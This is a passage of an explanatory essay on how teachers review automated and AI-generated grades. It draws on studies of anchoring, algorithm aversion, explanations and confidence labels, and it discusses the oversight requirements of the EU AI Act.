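A likely reason for the shared error is anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand pulls a person's final judgment toward it. Examiners showed signs of this long before they reviewed automated grades. In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, Murphy (1979) had two senior examiners re-mark the same 200 scripts from British school exams. Half of the scripts still carried the original examiner's marks and comments. Removing the marks and comments considerably changed how closely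 the two examiners agreed with each other and with the original marks.

University moderators, who check marks a colleague has already given, behave in a similar way. Garry, McCool and O'Neill (2005), in *Are Moderators Moderate?*, found that when moderators of politics exams could see the first mark, their own marks were closer to it than two markers' marks were when neither could see the other's. Suppose two lecturers would independently give an essay 58 and 66. If the second lecturer sees the 58 first, they may settle on 62, and the department will overestimate how closely its markers agree.

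Settling on 62 might be sensible, because the first lecturer's mark is some evidence of what the essay deserves. The Greek teachers had much less reason to compromise. Their checklist effectively determined the grade, so the 5 added no information they needed.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, tested what makes anchoring stronger or weaker. People's estimates moved further toward a number when it was more extreme or when they had other demands on their attention. Incentives made little or no difference. People who felt they knew more about the subject were less affected, though this was only a correlation. A tired teacher with a large pile of essays may therefore be more susceptible to anchoring than a teacher answering a seven-minute survey, and having more at stake may not protect them.

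Goulas and colleagues say their teachers anchored strongly on the 5, but the experiment can't show how strongly because every teacher saw that score. A group that graded the same work without seeing any score might not have given exactly 8 or 2 either. Some teachers may have thought certain parts of the exercise deserved more credit than others. Some may have been reluctant to give a student a 2, which would help explain why they corrected lenient errors less. Averaging the harsh and lenient results should roughly cancel out this generosity, and leaves a distance of about 1.7 points under either label.

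It is harder to rule out that some teachers avoid very high and very low grades, which would have moved them toward 5, the middle of the scale, even if they had ignored the grade on the screen. Anchoring is still the most plausible main explanation because it appears so reliably in other experiments. Deference to machines can't explain the error, because teachers also made it when they thought a colleague had given the grade.

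### Which teachers deferred to the algorithm

With harsh grades, the algorithm label had a clear effect among teachers under 51 (0.463 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.442), humanities teachers (0.533) and those who rated their technological literacy highly (0.486). The effect was small and could have been zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower.

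These results are weaker evidence of a difference between teachers than they seem. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if its true size is the same in both. Goulas and colleagues also compared the groups directly and advise caution, because the margins of error overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age. They looked at nine characteristics, which made it more likely that some pattern would appear by chance. Older teachers have usually taught for longer, but the label's effect didn't vary significantly with teaching experience, which makes the result for age less convincing.

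The "low" technology literacy half must have included many teachers who were fairly confident with technology, because teachers rated their own literacy from −5 to 5 and the median was 4. The four groups probably overlap. If younger teachers are more likely to be confident with technology, the age and technology results may partly describe the same people.

The subgroup estimates compare how each group of teachers treated the algorithm with how the same group treated a colleague, so they don't show which group was least likely to challenge the algorithm. Younger teachers could have a larger gap because they corrected colleagues' grades better than older teachers did, even if both groups corrected the algorithm's grades equally well. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article from one of the researchers' universities, nevertheless describes younger, more educated and technologically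 confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. To support that claim, the researchers would have to compare younger and older teachers who all saw the algorithm label.

### What the teachers said about AI grading

After the experiment, the researchers asked the same teachers how they used generative AI and what they thought of it. To prepare lessons, 48% used it at least weekly, while 26% had never tried it. About 41% recommended that students experiment with it, some with reservations. Only 16% urged other teachers to adopt it.

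The teachers were less enthusiastic about letting AI grade. On a scale from −5 to 5, they averaged 0.03 on whether AI could grade fairly, −1.03 on their willingness to let it grade, and −1.33 on whether letting it grade was ethically acceptable. Opinions varied widely, with standard deviations of about 3, so many teachers must have been in favor.

Some teachers explained their doubts in an open comment at the end. One asked whether AI could consider a student's illness or a teacher's absence. Another described grading a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. A third thought AI was fair and accurate in science but useful only as a tutor in the humanities. About three quarters of the comments that expressed reservations concerned ethics, mainly AI's inability to consider a student's circumstances, and a quarter concerned its technical limits.

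Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the gap between these views and the teachers' behavior was the most surprising finding. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way," she said. The gap exists on average, but the averages don't show that the same teachers both distrusted AI and deferred to it. A teacher could also, without contradiction, object to AI because it doesn't know about a student's illness and trust it to mark five short answers when the survey gives no personal details about the student.

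Teachers may also judge individual AI scores more favorably than their general opinions of AI suggest. In a second part of the poster study by Khan and colleagues, teachers saw three scores for each of ten student posters: the AI's, a teaching assistant's and a hybrid of the two. The researchers hid the sources and asked which score each teacher agreed with most. The assistant's score was the most popular for six posters and the AI's for the other four, although teachers doubted that AI could recognize empathy and context. The posters had no benchmark grade, so the study doesn't show whether teachers chose the better scores.

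### Whether the harsh algorithm seemed more competent

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the algorithm's harsh grade because they saw the algorithm as competent. After grading, teachers rated the source of the 5 on ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. In a mediation analysis similar to the one in the 2015 paper, perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300-point effect and perceived responsibility for 0.143. These shares can't be added together, and would exceed the whole effect if they were, because the ratings overlap and the researchers analyzed each one separately.

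There is a more serious problem with the explanation. The part of an effect that passes through ability ratings is the product of two quantities:

effect through ability = (label's effect on ability ratings) × (link between ability ratings and distance)

The reported product is positive, so both quantities must have the same sign. The paper also reports that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios, which makes the first quantity negative, so the second must be negative too. This would mean that, with harsh grades, teachers who thought less of the source's ability ended up further from the fair grade. That is the opposite of what we would expect if teachers accepted a grade because its source seemed able.

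The article doesn't resolve whether the algorithm label went with higher or lower perceived competence. Its discussion of the mediation analysis reports higher competence, while its summary of the ratings reports lower. Megalokonomou's public comments contain the same tension. She told Dolan that teachers rated AI as less competent than a colleague, but said in Monash Business School's article that people read strictness in AI as competence.

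Teachers rated a harsh colleague lower than a lenient one, but they rated the algorithm about the same in both scenarios. Strictness seems to have damaged the colleague's reputation without improving the algorithm's. Most teachers have known a colleague who marks too severely, and they may readily correct for it. They may not expect software to be too severe, or they may suspect that it applied a rule that isn't on the checklist. The experiment didn't test either idea.

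Another weakness, as in 2015, is that teachers gave their ratings after deciding whether to keep the 5, so the decision may have influenced the rating. For this reason, Goulas and colleagues call their evidence on mechanisms suggestive. They propose experiments to test whether teachers override the source less when it appears more reliable, for example because they have been shown its past accuracy.

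### How the result relates to the 2015 experiments

The experiment reported in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* doesn't support the headline's broad claim, which seems to contradict the research on algorithm aversion. Labeling a grade as the algorithm's or a colleague's had no detectable effect when the grade was lenient, and the teachers rated the algorithm worse than the colleague.

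The result for harsh grades doesn't refute the 2015 finding either, because the two experiments tested different things. Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people who had seen a model make errors would rely on it in future. The Greek teachers saw one grade and corrected it. They hadn't seen the algorithm make earlier errors, and they had no later grade on which to show a loss of confidence. Their opinion of the algorithm might have fallen when they noticed that the 5 was wrong, but nobody had asked for it beforehand, so a fall couldn't be measured.

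Logg and colleagues' label experiments are a closer comparison, since their participants hadn't seen the algorithm perform either. Giving a harsh 5 more weight because it supposedly came from an algorithm is algorithm appreciation, and it is also over-reliance because the 5 was wrong. Algorithm aversion could still follow if a teacher corrects only half of the first error but then rejects the next grade from the same source outright.

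The experiment also used only wrong grades. A teacher who distrusted every suggestion and relied on the checklist would have corrected them all, but the same teacher might reject correct grades when there was no checklist. We therefore can't tell whether teachers who corrected the 5 were good at recognizing errors or ignored the suggestion.

Real grading differs from the survey in other ways. A teacher who has used a system for months may know that it tends to be harsh, but the survey gave teachers no record of the algorithm's performance. Teachers also often grade when tired or short of time. Goulas and colleagues note that pressure and ambiguity could either increase reliance on an algorithm or prompt teachers to think more independently. The survey used only one suggested grade and one size of error, so teachers might respond differently to an error of one point or one that decides whether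 a student passes.

Most essays don't have a checklist that settles the grade. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) points out that experiments on reliance assume a correct answer, whereas teachers often judge AI output against a textbook or what they know about a student. Without a clear answer, a teacher has less reason to be sure that a 5 is wrong and can more easily defend giving it some weight. The Greek results may therefore understate how many wrong grades teachers accept, but it would also be harder to prove that accepting them was a mistake.

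### Other graders who saw a machine's score

Some studies ask people to grade first and then show them the machine's score, to see whether they revise their grades. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring (2024)*, ten trainee teachers and five experienced English teachers in China each marked 50 high-school essays alone. They then saw an AI system's scores, its confidence in them and its explanations, and could change their own marks. The system used a small language model that is now well out of date.

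| Markers | Agreement with benchmark, alone (QWK) | After seeing the AI's output (QWK) |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The system alone scored 0.73. The trainees improved significantly but still did worse than the system, so they must have kept some of their own errors or changed the wrong marks. The experienced teachers ended up slightly better than the system, but their improvement could have been chance (p = .13). None of the markers took a second look without the AI, so some of the improvement could have come from reconsidering the essays.

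The experienced teachers' marks also became more alike after they saw the AI's. The teachers may have become more accurate, but their marks would also converge if they all moved toward the same wrong number. The paper reports overall agreement and acknowledges that it didn't examine when unreliable AI feedback might mislead a marker.

*AI Knows Best? (2025)* looked at wrong suggestions separately. Tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring, and most of them saw an AI's suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, people who saw it made significantly more errors than a control group without AI. Among those who saw only the AI's answer, with no explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and members of the public 76%. People would have made some of these mistakes without help, so the difference from the control group is better evidence of harm than the percentages. Tutors'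 experience seems to have protected them a little. The task wasn't grading, but unlike the Greek experiment, the study included a group that never saw the wrong answer.

*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues, found no reliable difference in average error between trainee teachers who saw an AI's prediction before making their own and those who predicted first. The 59 trainees predicted 25 students' final grades from eight facts about each student, including grades in the first two terms. Those who predicted first could revise their predictions after seeing the AI's.

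The order could still do harm. Seeing the AI's prediction first may have made trainees accept more good predictions and more bad ones, so that the gains and losses cancelled out, as with the radiologists. The trainees were also predicting known outcomes from a table of facts, which is closer to the 2015 experiments than to reading an essay.

Wang and colleagues' study offers some evidence on whether disagreement alone reduces trust, which the 2015 experiments left open. The trainees never learned the students' true grades. After each prediction, they rated their trust in the AI's recommendation and their confidence in their own decision. Both ratings were lower when their decision differed from the AI's, and trust fell much more than confidence. This fits the worry that teachers treat an unexpected grade as an error by the software. But people who have just rejected a recommendation will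 naturally say they trust it less, and the ratings don't show whether the trainees trusted the AI less on the next student.

*AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues, 2026) describes a study closer to everyday grading, with six teacher educators at an Australian university. Trainee teachers there submit a large portfolio of lesson plans, student work and reflections in their final year. The assessors marked one portfolio as usual and a different one with a tool based on GPT-4, which suggested scores, drafted comments and quoted evidence from the portfolio. The researchers asked them to form an initial judgment before looking at the tool's output, and to check its suggestions against the portfolio.

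The tool's feedback broadly agreed with the assessors' conclusions in 78% of the judgments that the researchers compared, though in a third of those it emphasized different evidence. It reached a different conclusion in 15%, and in the other 7% it found evidence the assessors hadn't mentioned. The assessors treated disagreements as a reason to go back to the portfolio and explain their thinking. They often softened the tool's claims when the evidence was thin, and several said they had to slow down over borderline cases because a fluent draft could hide a weak argument.

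Those comments suggest careful review, but the marking times cast doubt on it. The average fell from 79 minutes without the tool to about 13 with it, and one assessor went from 175 minutes to about 25. Assessors at the university normally spend three to four hours on a portfolio. Those in the study attributed the saving to having less to write, but 13 minutes leaves little time to read a large portfolio, form an independent judgment and then verify the tool's evidence. The second portfolio may also have been easier, and everyone had already practised on the first. The study doesn't report how often assessors changed their initial judgment or whether the final marks were right, so it can't show whether they caught the tool's mistakes or accepted them.

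Two larger trials could fill some of these gaps. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to have 1,500 teachers grade several short pieces of work with no AI grade, with an AI grade, or with an AI grade and a brief explanation. Comparing the first two conditions would show how much the AI grade alone changes the grades teachers give. Some of the AI grades would be wrong, so the trial could also measure whether teachers can tell which ones are right.

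The other trial is about bias as well as accuracy. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to give 3,000 teachers a piece of real student work under different students' names. A third of the teachers would mark it alone, a third would use an ordinary chatbot, and a third would use an assistant designed to give either fair or harsh advice. The harsh version would show whether teachers still defer to harsh advice when they can question it. Neither trial's registry entry lists results yet.

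## What helps teachers rely on the right grades and correct the wrong ones?

A useful remedy would raise teachers' acceptance of right automated grades by more than it raises their acceptance of wrong ones. A school that told teachers to ignore the software would stop them from accepting its wrong grades, but they would also disregard all the right ones. If it told them to accept every grade, they would no longer reject right ones but would miss every error.

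The teacher in the 100-essay example accepted 88% of the software's right grades and 60% of its wrong ones. Suppose a remedy raises both rates by 6 percentage points. The teacher would finish with 85 right grades instead of 81, because the software is usually right. But they would also accept ten wrong grades instead of nine, and would be no better at telling right grades from wrong ones. If the software had been right on only 40 of the essays, the same change would have left them with about one fewer right grade.

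Many studies of algorithm aversion measure only how often people use the algorithm. For instance, telling people that an algorithm can learn makes them more willing to use it, but it would do so whether or not the algorithm's advice was good.

### Letting teachers adjust the grade

The best-known remedy is to let people change the algorithm's output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports three experiments in which participants used nine facts about each of a set of real high-school students to predict how the students had ranked on a standardized math test. The researchers told everyone that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first two experiments, most participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own, and were paid more if the forecasts they chose were accurate. The researchers varied how much people who chose the model could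 change its forecasts.

| Study | Participants | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory | None | 32% |
| 1 | Laboratory | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| 1 | Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% |
| 2 | Online | None | 47% |
| 2 | Online | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 71% |
| 2 | Online | Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | 71% |
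| 2 | Online | Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | 68% |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could change its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could change them by up to 10. Two percentiles is about a fifth of a point on a ten-point grading scale. People who could move a forecast by up to 2 percentiles moved it by an average of 1.3, and those who could move it by up to 10 moved it by an average of 5. In both studies, people who could make changes forecast more accurately than people who couldn't, because more of them used the model.

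Teachers can usually change any grade by any amount, so most schools already offer the control that made the model attractive. A fourth group in Study 1 had similar freedom, since they saw each of the model's forecasts and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by an average of 8.2 percentiles, compared with 18.7 for people who made forecasts without seeing the model's. They were also more accurate than the group that couldn't change the model's forecasts.

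Study 3 tested whether people would keep using the model after learning how far off their forecasts had been. The 818 online participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned their average error, and chose a method for ten more. Over 80% in every group chose a method that used the model. Among those who had been able to adjust it in the first round, 30% now chose to use it without any changes, compared with 12% of those who had not. (Those who couldn't adjust it had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they hadn't seen how badly they might do.)

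The table shows how accurate people were in the second round.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 18.2 |
| The model, changed by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| The model, changed freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

People chose these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or unlimited changes, and those offered limited changes were more accurate overall and about as satisfied. Small changes did no detectable harm.

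A school could consider limiting how much a teacher can change a grade alone. Suppose the limit is one point and a teacher wants to raise the software's 5 to an 8. The limit reduces the final error from three points to one if the essay deserves a 5, but creates a two-point error if it deserves an 8. It helps only if teachers' large changes are wrong more often than they are right. It would also have prevented the Lowell district from replacing a 0 with a 6, so any limit would need an exception, such as allowing a larger change if a colleague who hasn't seen either grade agrees. Nobody seems to have tested such a limit on teachers, and the 2018 paper acknowledges that large changes may help when people have important information the model lacks.

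Letting people adjust forecasts makes them more willing to use those from other people as well as those from algorithms. In a supplementary experiment, allowing changes of up to 5 percentiles raised participants' use of the model from 46% to 69%, and their use of another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. Since the other participant was no expert, the second increase shows the weakness of this remedy, which is that people like having some control over advice whatever its quality.

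Letting graders freely edit AI suggestions has worked well for comments on essays. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Some students got feedback from teaching assistants alone, and others got feedback from teaching assistants who could adopt, edit or discard each AI suggestion. According to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them*, the students whose feedback involved AI revised their essays better, by about the difference between the 50th and 70th percentiles. The assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgments about how essays met the rubric. It's unclear whether the other 12% were the AI's mistakes, but the better revisions are evidence that the combined feedback was useful.

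### Explaining the grade

An explanation could help a teacher see that a surprising 5 is right or that the software misread the essay, but it could also make a wrong 5 sound convincing.

Feldman-Maggor and colleagues showed 41 practicing chemistry teachers recommendations from an educational AI system with several kinds of explanation. The teachers understood explanations based on the subject better than explanations based on the data behind the recommendation. Teachers who understood a recommendation better also tended to trust and accept it more. This is useful for designing teachers' software, because teachers can't use an explanation they don't understand to check a recommendation. But a persuasive explanation of a bad recommendation would also increase understanding, trust and acceptance, so these results can't show that the teachers made better decisions.

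*AI Knows Best?*, the study of tutoring decisions, measured separately how often participants accepted right and wrong AI suggestions. The participants, 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. In each set of 20 cases with AI help, the AI was wrong in four. Participants sometimes saw only the AI's answer and sometimes also saw written reasons for it.

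| Participants | What they saw | Accepted right suggestions | Accepted wrong suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | Answer only | 79.4% | 66.0% | 13.4 points |
| Tutors | Answer and reasons | 84.4% | 75.0% | 9.4 points |
| Public | Answer only | 86.6% | 75.5% | 11.1 points |
| Public | Answer and reasons | 88.5% | 79.7% | 8.8 points |

Written reasons made both groups accept more suggestions, both right and wrong, and acceptance rose more for the wrong ones. The change in the last column could be due to chance, since each person saw only four wrong suggestions of each kind. Reasons didn't make participants significantly more accurate, and tutors took about 10 seconds per case with them, compared with 6 when they saw only the answer and 7 when they worked without AI. Highlighting the relevant words made no significant difference to either kind of mistake.

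The results were slightly better in an experiment on used-car prices. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, gave 240 online participants advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. With explanations, participants accepted right advice more often (74.6%, up from 69.9%) but corrected wrong advice less often (37.7%, down from 40.0%). They made more right decisions overall, mainly because they followed the advice more often and it was usually right.

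The same experiment tested another way of making the AI more transparent, which was to show some participants the two assessments it combined, one based on photographs of the car and the other on its specifications. Participants followed the advice more often when they saw that the assessments agreed, but seeing them disagree made no difference. The researchers had made the advice equally accurate in both cases, so agreement did not mean the advice was more likely to be right. Grading software that reports agreement between two AI markers could have the same effect, and Corsi and colleagues found that models share many of their errors.

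Explanations may work better when they make an answer easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations increased people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. It also cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For an essay, the nearest equivalent to a source might be the sentence that lost the student a mark, shown next to the rubric line it failed to meet.

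In *Smarter Together*, Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) tested a similar approach with 14 practicing teachers. Their software grades short answers in primary-school mathematics. It finds the relevant marking rules, writes a rubric, has two AI markers grade the answer separately, settles any disagreement, and labels its confidence as high or low. Teachers saw either a short summary of its reasons or a step-by-step explanation that included the rubric and the marking rules. The table covers cases where teachers chose to look at the AI's mark.

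| Explanation | AI's confidence | Teachers kept right marks | Teachers changed wrong marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | High | 95% | 57% |
| Summary | High | 87% | 64% |
| Step by step | Low | 86% | 62% |
| Summary | Low | 64% | 69% |

When the AI's confidence was high, the longer explanations raised acceptance of right marks by 8 points and of wrong marks by 7, so they mostly made teachers more accepting whether or not the mark was right. When confidence was low, they raised acceptance of right marks by 22 points and of wrong marks by 7. Schools should want this larger gain in accepting right marks, but 14 teachers are too few to settle the matter, and two of the three researchers work for an educational technology company.

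Uma and colleagues suggest showing summaries first for low-confidence marks, with the full steps one click away, because summaries alert teachers to the risk quickly. But compared with the longer explanations, summaries led teachers to change 7 more of every 100 wrong marks and 22 more of every 100 right ones. If every change made a wrong mark right or a right mark wrong, summaries would leave more marks correct than the longer explanations only when more than three quarters of the low-confidence marks were wrong to begin with.

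The interviews help explain these results. One teacher accepted marks with step-by-step explanations because the AI had used the correct rubric, though this doesn't guarantee that it applied the rubric correctly. Another valued the steps as a record to show parents who appealed. The teachers reported slightly more trust in the summaries but accepted more marks with the step-by-step explanations, so a school that chose between the two by asking teachers which they trusted would have misjudged which led them to accept more marks.

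### Training teachers

Nazaretsky and colleagues developed a training program for schoolteachers around an assessment tool called AI-Grader. Science teachers used the tool on both invented and real data. The program explained how AI makes decisions, particularly compared with human experts, and how it could complement teachers without replacing them. These explanations reduced teachers' concerns and increased their trust.

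More trust helps if teachers had been rejecting sound grades, but it could do harm if they were already accepting bad ones. The comparison with human experts may be the most valuable part of the training, because teachers who know that experts also disagree have less reason to treat every unexpected grade as a fault. To test this, researchers would need to give teachers a mix of right and wrong grades before and after the training.

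Later work hasn't filled this gap. WISE's *Demystifying AI* (2025) evaluates professional development for schoolteachers, but on the much broader subject of bringing AI into teaching. Goulas and colleagues recommend training teachers to interpret a system's confidence and reasons, but did not test any training. EducationHQ's *Teachers more likely to trust AI than humans even when it's wrong* reports that these researchers are considering research on simple, low-cost ways to change how teachers use AI.

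Uma and colleagues propose exercises in which teachers have to find and correct AI grading errors, much as pilots practice for autopilot failures. The exercises should also include plenty of right grades, some of them surprising, because a teacher who practiced only on errors would learn to always overrule the software. Exam boards already have suitable answers with definitive marks, and a school could build a smaller set from essays that several teachers have marked separately.

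This training would need feedback. Teachers could see one running total of the right grades they had made wrong and another of the wrong grades they had corrected, much as the German students saw what the algorithm would have earned them. This idea extends a result from students to teachers and remains untested.

### Telling teachers how often the system is wrong

If people lose confidence in an algorithm because they expected it to be nearly perfect, telling them its error rate beforehand might reduce that loss. The 2018 experiments can't show whether it does, because every participant knew the model's average error. But in both studies, more than half of the participants who couldn't change the model's forecasts still rejected it, so disclosing the error rate isn't enough to make most people use a better algorithm.

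People may distrust algorithms partly because they compare an algorithm's error rate with their own target instead of with a person's error rate, as Dietvorst's later research suggests. Schools should therefore give teachers the error rates of both the automated grader and human graders, measured on the same essays.

The figures also need to come from the school's own work, since accuracy elsewhere may not carry over. OpRaise, a project that tested AI marking at several institutions, advises each institution to test the exact system it plans to use on its own assessments, then keep monitoring it. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), based on a semester of a bioinformatics course, recommends a dry run on work that people have already graded. In that study, small changes in a rubric's wording could significantly affect grading accuracy, and the models were sometimes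 unpredictably pedantic.

A dry run should use two sets of work, one for improving the instructions and the other for measuring accuracy. With only one set, the instructions may fit its quirks and the measured accuracy will be too high. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 versions of the prompt with each model, then tested the best one on different assignments. The versions differed in how specific the criteria were, whether the model received guidance on the spread of marks, and whether it graded the work as a whole, criterion by criterion, or by choosing a degree class first.

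A small trial can reveal severity more reliably than accuracy. Suppose a teacher compares the software's grades with agreed grades on 30 essays, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The margin of error for the average difference is:

1.96 × 1.5 ÷ √30 = 0.54 points

A trial of 30 essays is precise enough to show that the software marks a full point too low. But if the software gave the right grade on 85% of them, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell good software from mediocre software. A colleague should also mark some of the essays separately, so that the teacher's marks aren't the only benchmark.

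A trial also lets teachers watch the software make mistakes, which the 2015 experiments suggest could reduce their confidence in it. *AI Knows Best?* made the AI's first five suggestions correct so that early errors wouldn't put participants off. A school can't honestly arrange that, but it can show teachers the totals for the software and for a colleague before they look at individual essays. Nobody has tested whether this would prevent the loss of confidence.

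### Deciding what the teacher marks, and when

A school can also change which essays teachers review and the order in which they work. The obvious protection against anchoring is to have the teacher mark an essay before seeing the software's grade. Jisc, a body that supports technology in British universities and colleges, has been running a trial of AI marking. Drawing on that trial, Moule (2026) argues in *The practicalities of keeping the human in the loop* that institutions have to design human oversight into the work from the start. *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a suggestion that academics make notes on the student's work before they see any AI feedback. The AI would then check the work against the detailed criteria and write up the comments.

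The advice to mark first comes from a trial that did not test it. In the closest test, Wang and colleagues found no reliable benefit from having trainee teachers make their own predictions first. Marking first may also make teachers more likely to reject correct automated grades, because a teacher who has already settled on an 8 may want to defend it.

Asking teachers to mark first may not be enough, either. The Australian assessors had a similar instruction, but their marking times were so short that they may not have followed it. Software could enforce the order by hiding its grade until the teacher has entered one. The teacher could then compare the two grades and reread only the essays where they differ widely.

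Careful checking removes much of the time saving that made the software attractive. Participants in Jisc's trial noted that there seems to be little point in using the AI if a lecturer puts significant effort into reviewing both the work and the AI's feedback, but that a lecturer who trusts the AI enough to save time may only glance at the work and click "next". Moule told Times Higher Education that the benefit may be richer and faster feedback instead of shorter hours.

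Two quicker procedures have the teacher mark only some essays, either a random sample or those on which the software is least confident. The table gives an invented example in which the software has graded 15 of 100 essays wrongly and the teacher needs ten minutes to mark an essay. It assumes that 9 of the 15 errors are among the 20 essays with the lowest confidence.

| Procedure | Essays the teacher marks | Time | Wrong grades among them |
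|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every essay first | 100 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 15 |
| Second-mark a random tenth | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 or 2, on average |
| Mark the 20 least confident | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 9 |

The random sample contains few of the errors and has nearly a one-in-five chance of containing none. It is meant to measure how well the software is grading. Ten essays from each of ten assignments would give a school a reasonable estimate for the year and might show a change after an update. The second marker should not see the software's grade, to avoid anchoring, and somebody has to act on the results.

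Sending low-confidence cases to the teacher is much more efficient if the software's confidence is usually lower when its grade is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its errors, the 20 essays would contain only three errors on average. Uma and colleagues cite research on AI grading in which 22% of wrong scores came with high confidence. A teacher who reviewed only the low-confidence cases would never see those errors.

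The teachers in the study took the confidence label seriously. With step-by-step explanations, they accepted the AI's mark without re-marking in 84% of high-confidence cases and 48% of low-confidence ones. With summaries, the figures were 73% and 38%. But the label didn't help them tell right marks from wrong ones within each group. With summaries, a low-confidence label made teachers 5 points more likely to change a wrong mark and 23 points more likely to change a right one. The label is mainly useful for deciding where to look, and teachers still need the rubric and the student's work to decide what is wrong.

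The time saved also depends on the length of the answer. Teachers in the study were quickest marking on their own for questions worth one or two marks, but slowest that way for questions worth four. They could choose which answers to mark, so they may have kept the easiest. Checking software's work on very short answers may therefore take more time than it saves, while the potential saving is greater for essays.

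Schools should also consider how much a mistake would matter. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent on handwritten university exams. Its total scores correlated at 0.97 with human scores but were 0.68 marks too high on average. An error of that size could change the result for a student at the edge of a grade band, though it is trivial for one in the middle. The paper recommends having a person review every grade before it becomes official. A school that can't review every grade could have a teacher check the essays just above and just below each boundary, even when the software was confident.

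### What the law requires of a reviewer

The European Union's AI Act treats software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, with some exceptions for minor tasks. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults and unexpected results, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system.

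Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". It doesn't mention the opposite tendency, to reject output that is right, although a reviewer who interprets the output correctly should avoid both.

A separate article requires the organization that uses the system, such as a school or exam board, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A teacher who has ninety essays to check by Monday and no training in how the software fails might not meet these requirements, even if the software lets them change the grade.

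Under the original Act, these duties would apply to grading systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so a school should check which date is in force before making plans.

These rules specify what a reviewer must be able to do, but not a procedure for doing it. Article 14 doesn't require a teacher to mark before seeing the software's grade or to second-mark any share of the essays, though it does require at least two people to verify a match separately for some uses of remote biometric identification. Jisc's rule for its trial was even more general. A person had to retain oversight wherever AI marked students' work or gave feedback, and the participating institutions then found that this oversight could be minimal.

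Texas's law on automatic rescoring is more specific, so a district can verify compliance by counting the tests. But a person who rescores a test can still make a mistake, and the rule doesn't protect students whose tests it doesn't cover. Compliance with Article 14 is harder to verify, because awareness of automation bias leaves no record. When the software graded too harshly, the Greek teachers could change the grade but left about half of the error in place. To find out whether its reviewers were doing better, a school would have to record the software's grade and the teacher's final grade for each essay, then compare a sample of both with a benchmark.
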